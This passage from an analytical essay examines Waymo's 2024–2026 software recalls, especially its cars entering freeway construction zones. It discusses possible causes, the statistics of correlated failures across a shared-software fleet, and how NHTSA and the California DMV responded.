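### Freeway work zones

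The freeway failures involved more cars and proved harder to fix. In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction.

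Waymo gave two possible causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars. A car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might wrongly prioritise avoiding another freeway hazard over staying out of the zone. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge. This fits the second cause, although it is only one person's impression.

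Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June. It recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

Accounts differ on when Waymo's cars returned to freeways. Waymo told the regulator that it began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July, and Sataua also places it in late July. Waymo may have started with a few cars or without passengers, but its filing gives only the date.

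Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but the update did not prevent the incidents three days later. The quoted wording suggests that the update did more to steer cars away from closures than to help them recognise closures.

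It is unclear which of these incidents was the one near Burlingame that prompted California to act. Sataua dates it to 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which better fits the incident involving three cars on 9 November. If the later date is right, the Burlingame cars entered the closure after the latest update.

In a separate incident, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder of a San Francisco freeway to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

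On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which apparently cover its whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that stopped at a police officer's hand signal but did not stay stopped. Waymo had fixed the second problem before filing, but at the end of November it still had no permanent remedy for the first and was keeping its cars off freeways.

Waymo has now issued at least eight software recalls since the start of 2024. Three of the earlier ones are covered in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* *24E-013* (2024), *24E-049* (2024) and *25E-034* (2025).

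| Filed | Cars | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged where a towed pickup truck was heading |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into floodwater on faster roads |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones |
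| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals |

The number of cars rises because the fleet has grown. It doesn't measure how serious each defect was or how many cars made the mistake.

### Were these failures of generalisation?

The recalls only partly fit the argument from coverage. A car may have received an input unlike anything in its training data, but it may also have recognised the situation and ranked the dangers wrongly, or lacked information that a map could have supplied.

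| Failure | Unfamiliar input | Wrong priority | Missing map information |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Unlikely, since the cars first stopped or began to | Yes | No |
| Floodwater | Unlikely, since the car detected the water | Probably | Partly |
| Phoenix ramps | Possible, since the cars did not recognise the closures | Not reported | Yes, since the closures were planned |
| Bay Area cones | Possible | Possible | Not reported |

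The oldest case is also the clearest example of an unfamiliar input. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo car's software predicted that the pickup would move in the direction it faced, and the car hit it. Few driving recordings had probably included a vehicle being towed this way.

Work zones, by contrast, are hard to call rare. Lists of what a driverless car must handle routinely include them, and Waymo had driven on freeways for years before it carried passengers there.

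The coverage argument could still hold if the closures that confused the cars were unusual, since a common category can contain many uncommon members, as the earlier count of lane closures showed. But this explanation makes the argument hard to test, because almost any failure involves some detail that the training data lacked. The filings also include no count of the closures that the cars handled correctly, so nobody outside Waymo can work out whether the cars failed at one closure in ten or one in 10,000.

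Engineers could test the explanations by simulating the moments before a Bay Area car entered the cones, with the other hazard removed. If the simulated car then stayed out of the closed lane, the cause was its priorities. If it still drove in, they could make the cones more conspicuous or add the closure to the map and see which change kept it out. Waymo may well have run such tests, but its filing joins the two causes with "and/or".

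A car may prioritise the wrong hazard because it has failed to generalise. Suppose it has learned to keep out of construction zones and to swerve away from vehicles that drift towards it, but has seldom had to do both at once. Its mistake would then resemble the failures of recombination in the experiments on images and modules. A few hundred varied examples of the two hazards together might correct it, but more footage of ordinary closures would not.

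The school-bus failure does not fit even this broader description, because the same cars had handled the situation correctly until Waymo changed how they predicted other vehicles' behaviour. A conventional program can break in the same way when a programmer changes one component that another relies on. A wider training set might not have prevented the failure, but varied tests with a stopped school bus before each release could have revealed it.

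Missing map information is only part of the explanation for the Phoenix failures. A map that showed the planned closures would have kept the cars off the ramps, but the closures also had signs, which a human driver without a map would have been expected to read. A map can compensate when a car fails to see or understand a sign, but it is no use when a crash closed the road ten minutes ago. The flood recall shows the same limits. Weather restrictions keep cars away from roads that are likely to flood, but they do not change how the cars respond to deep water.

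Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) notes that experts had expected freeways to be the easiest roads for driverless cars. On an ordinary day they probably are, since nobody crosses them and all the traffic in a lane moves the same way. That regularity makes exceptions more dangerous, because a car that relies on it has less time to notice a change. Stopping in a fast lane while remote staff look at the scene may be as risky as driving on. The flood defect also appeared only on faster roads.

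As premise 3 states, agents in open environments sometimes make serious mistakes, but thin data are only one cause, and seldom the one best supported by these filings. Premise 4 should put more emphasis on repairing failures, which was harder than finding them. Waymo knew about the freeway problem from April, but in the seven months to November it could not fix the fault and know that the fix would hold. It had not reported an injury from the problem by then, and restricting where the cars drove limited the danger each time.

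### Safe on average and wrong together

Even if a driverless fleet has few crashes overall, many of its cars can make the same mistake because they share software. Suppose 100 vehicles pass a road closure in one night, and each has a 1% chance of entering it. With human drivers who err independently, one vehicle enters on average, and the chance that ten or more do is below one in a million.

Now suppose all 100 cars run the same software, which misreads one closure in 100 and responds to a given closure the same way every time. The average is still one entry per closure, but all 100 cars enter the same closure and none enter the other 99.

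Real fleets fall between these extremes. If $N$ cars each fail with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two cars' failures, the variance in the number of failures is

$$Np(1-p)\left[1+(N-1)\rho\right].$$

If 100 cars each have a 1% chance of failing, the variance in the number of failures is about 1 when the correlation between failures, $\rho$, is 0, about 11 when $\rho = 0.1$ and 99 when $\rho = 1$. The average number of failures is 1 whatever the value of $\rho$, so $\rho$ can't be estimated from averages.

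The errors in the filings cluster, as correlated errors would. Five cars entered Phoenix work zones on one day, and seven entered closed Bay Area lanes on another. The backward-facing pickup is an even clearer example, because a second Waymo hit it a few minutes after the first. Human errors are also partly correlated, since a badly placed sign can mislead one driver after another. But people differ in what they notice, and many will follow a driver ahead who has found the right way through.

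Such clusters would barely change crash statistics even if they were more harmful. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over Waymo's 270 million miles. Waymo's cars would then have had about 180. The filings and news reports describe 24 cars that entered freeway closures in 2026. If each had caused an additional injury crash, the total would be 204, and Waymo could still report about 80% fewer than human drivers. In fact, none of the autumn incursions caused a collision, so they do not affect the crash rate.

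The average still matters. Someone choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi on a city street has good reason to care about total injuries and very little reason to care whether the cars' errors are correlated. The correlation matters more to a road crew, which could encounter several cars making the same error in one night, and to a city, where a fleet can block many streets at once, as happened during the San Francisco power cut.

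Shared software also makes faults quicker to fix. Waymo took 12 days to correct how its 3,067 cars responded to school buses. But shared software can also spread faults, and this one had reached the fleet through an earlier release. Releasing each version to a few cars first reduces this risk, although a fault that appears only at unusual road closures may not show up before the rest of the fleet receives it.

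### What regulators required

Waymo's own safety board decided on the school-bus, flood and work-zone recalls, but filing a recall brings obligations. In a letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the permanent remedy and reminded the company that it must submit eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. These duties let the regulator follow a recall over several years, but they don't require Waymo to prove that a remedy works before its cars return to the road. The school-bus inquiry began almost a year after the correction.

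California went further, ordering Waymo's robotaxis off freeways while letting city services continue. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order restricts both the permit under which Waymo carries the public and the one for driverless testing. Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. According to Sataua, the restriction will remain until the company shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

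The DMV thus judged the cars by one kind of situation rather than by their average performance. But if Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers on freeways too, the ban moves passengers into more dangerous vehicles and may cause more injuries than it prevents. The published figures are not enough to settle this, since they come mostly from other roads. Passengers gain from a safer journey, but the people most at risk in a closed lane are construction workers, who did not choose to take part.

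Reimer thinks robotaxis will need to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers if they are to expand. That is stricter than requiring them to be safer on average, but it still measures overall safety, so a fleet could meet it while continuing to misread one type of road closure.

The DMV's condition is closer to what the failures call for, but it will be difficult to meet convincingly. By the calculation used earlier for overturned lorries, showing with 95% confidence that the cars mishandle fewer than 1% of closures takes about 300 encounters without a failure. These have to be 300 different closures. If 100 cars pass the same cones and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much evidence as

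$$\frac{100}{1+99 \times 0.1} \approx 9$$

independent encounters, and if the cars always respond alike, they provide as much as one. Any substantial change to the software would also raise the question of how many of the 300 still count.
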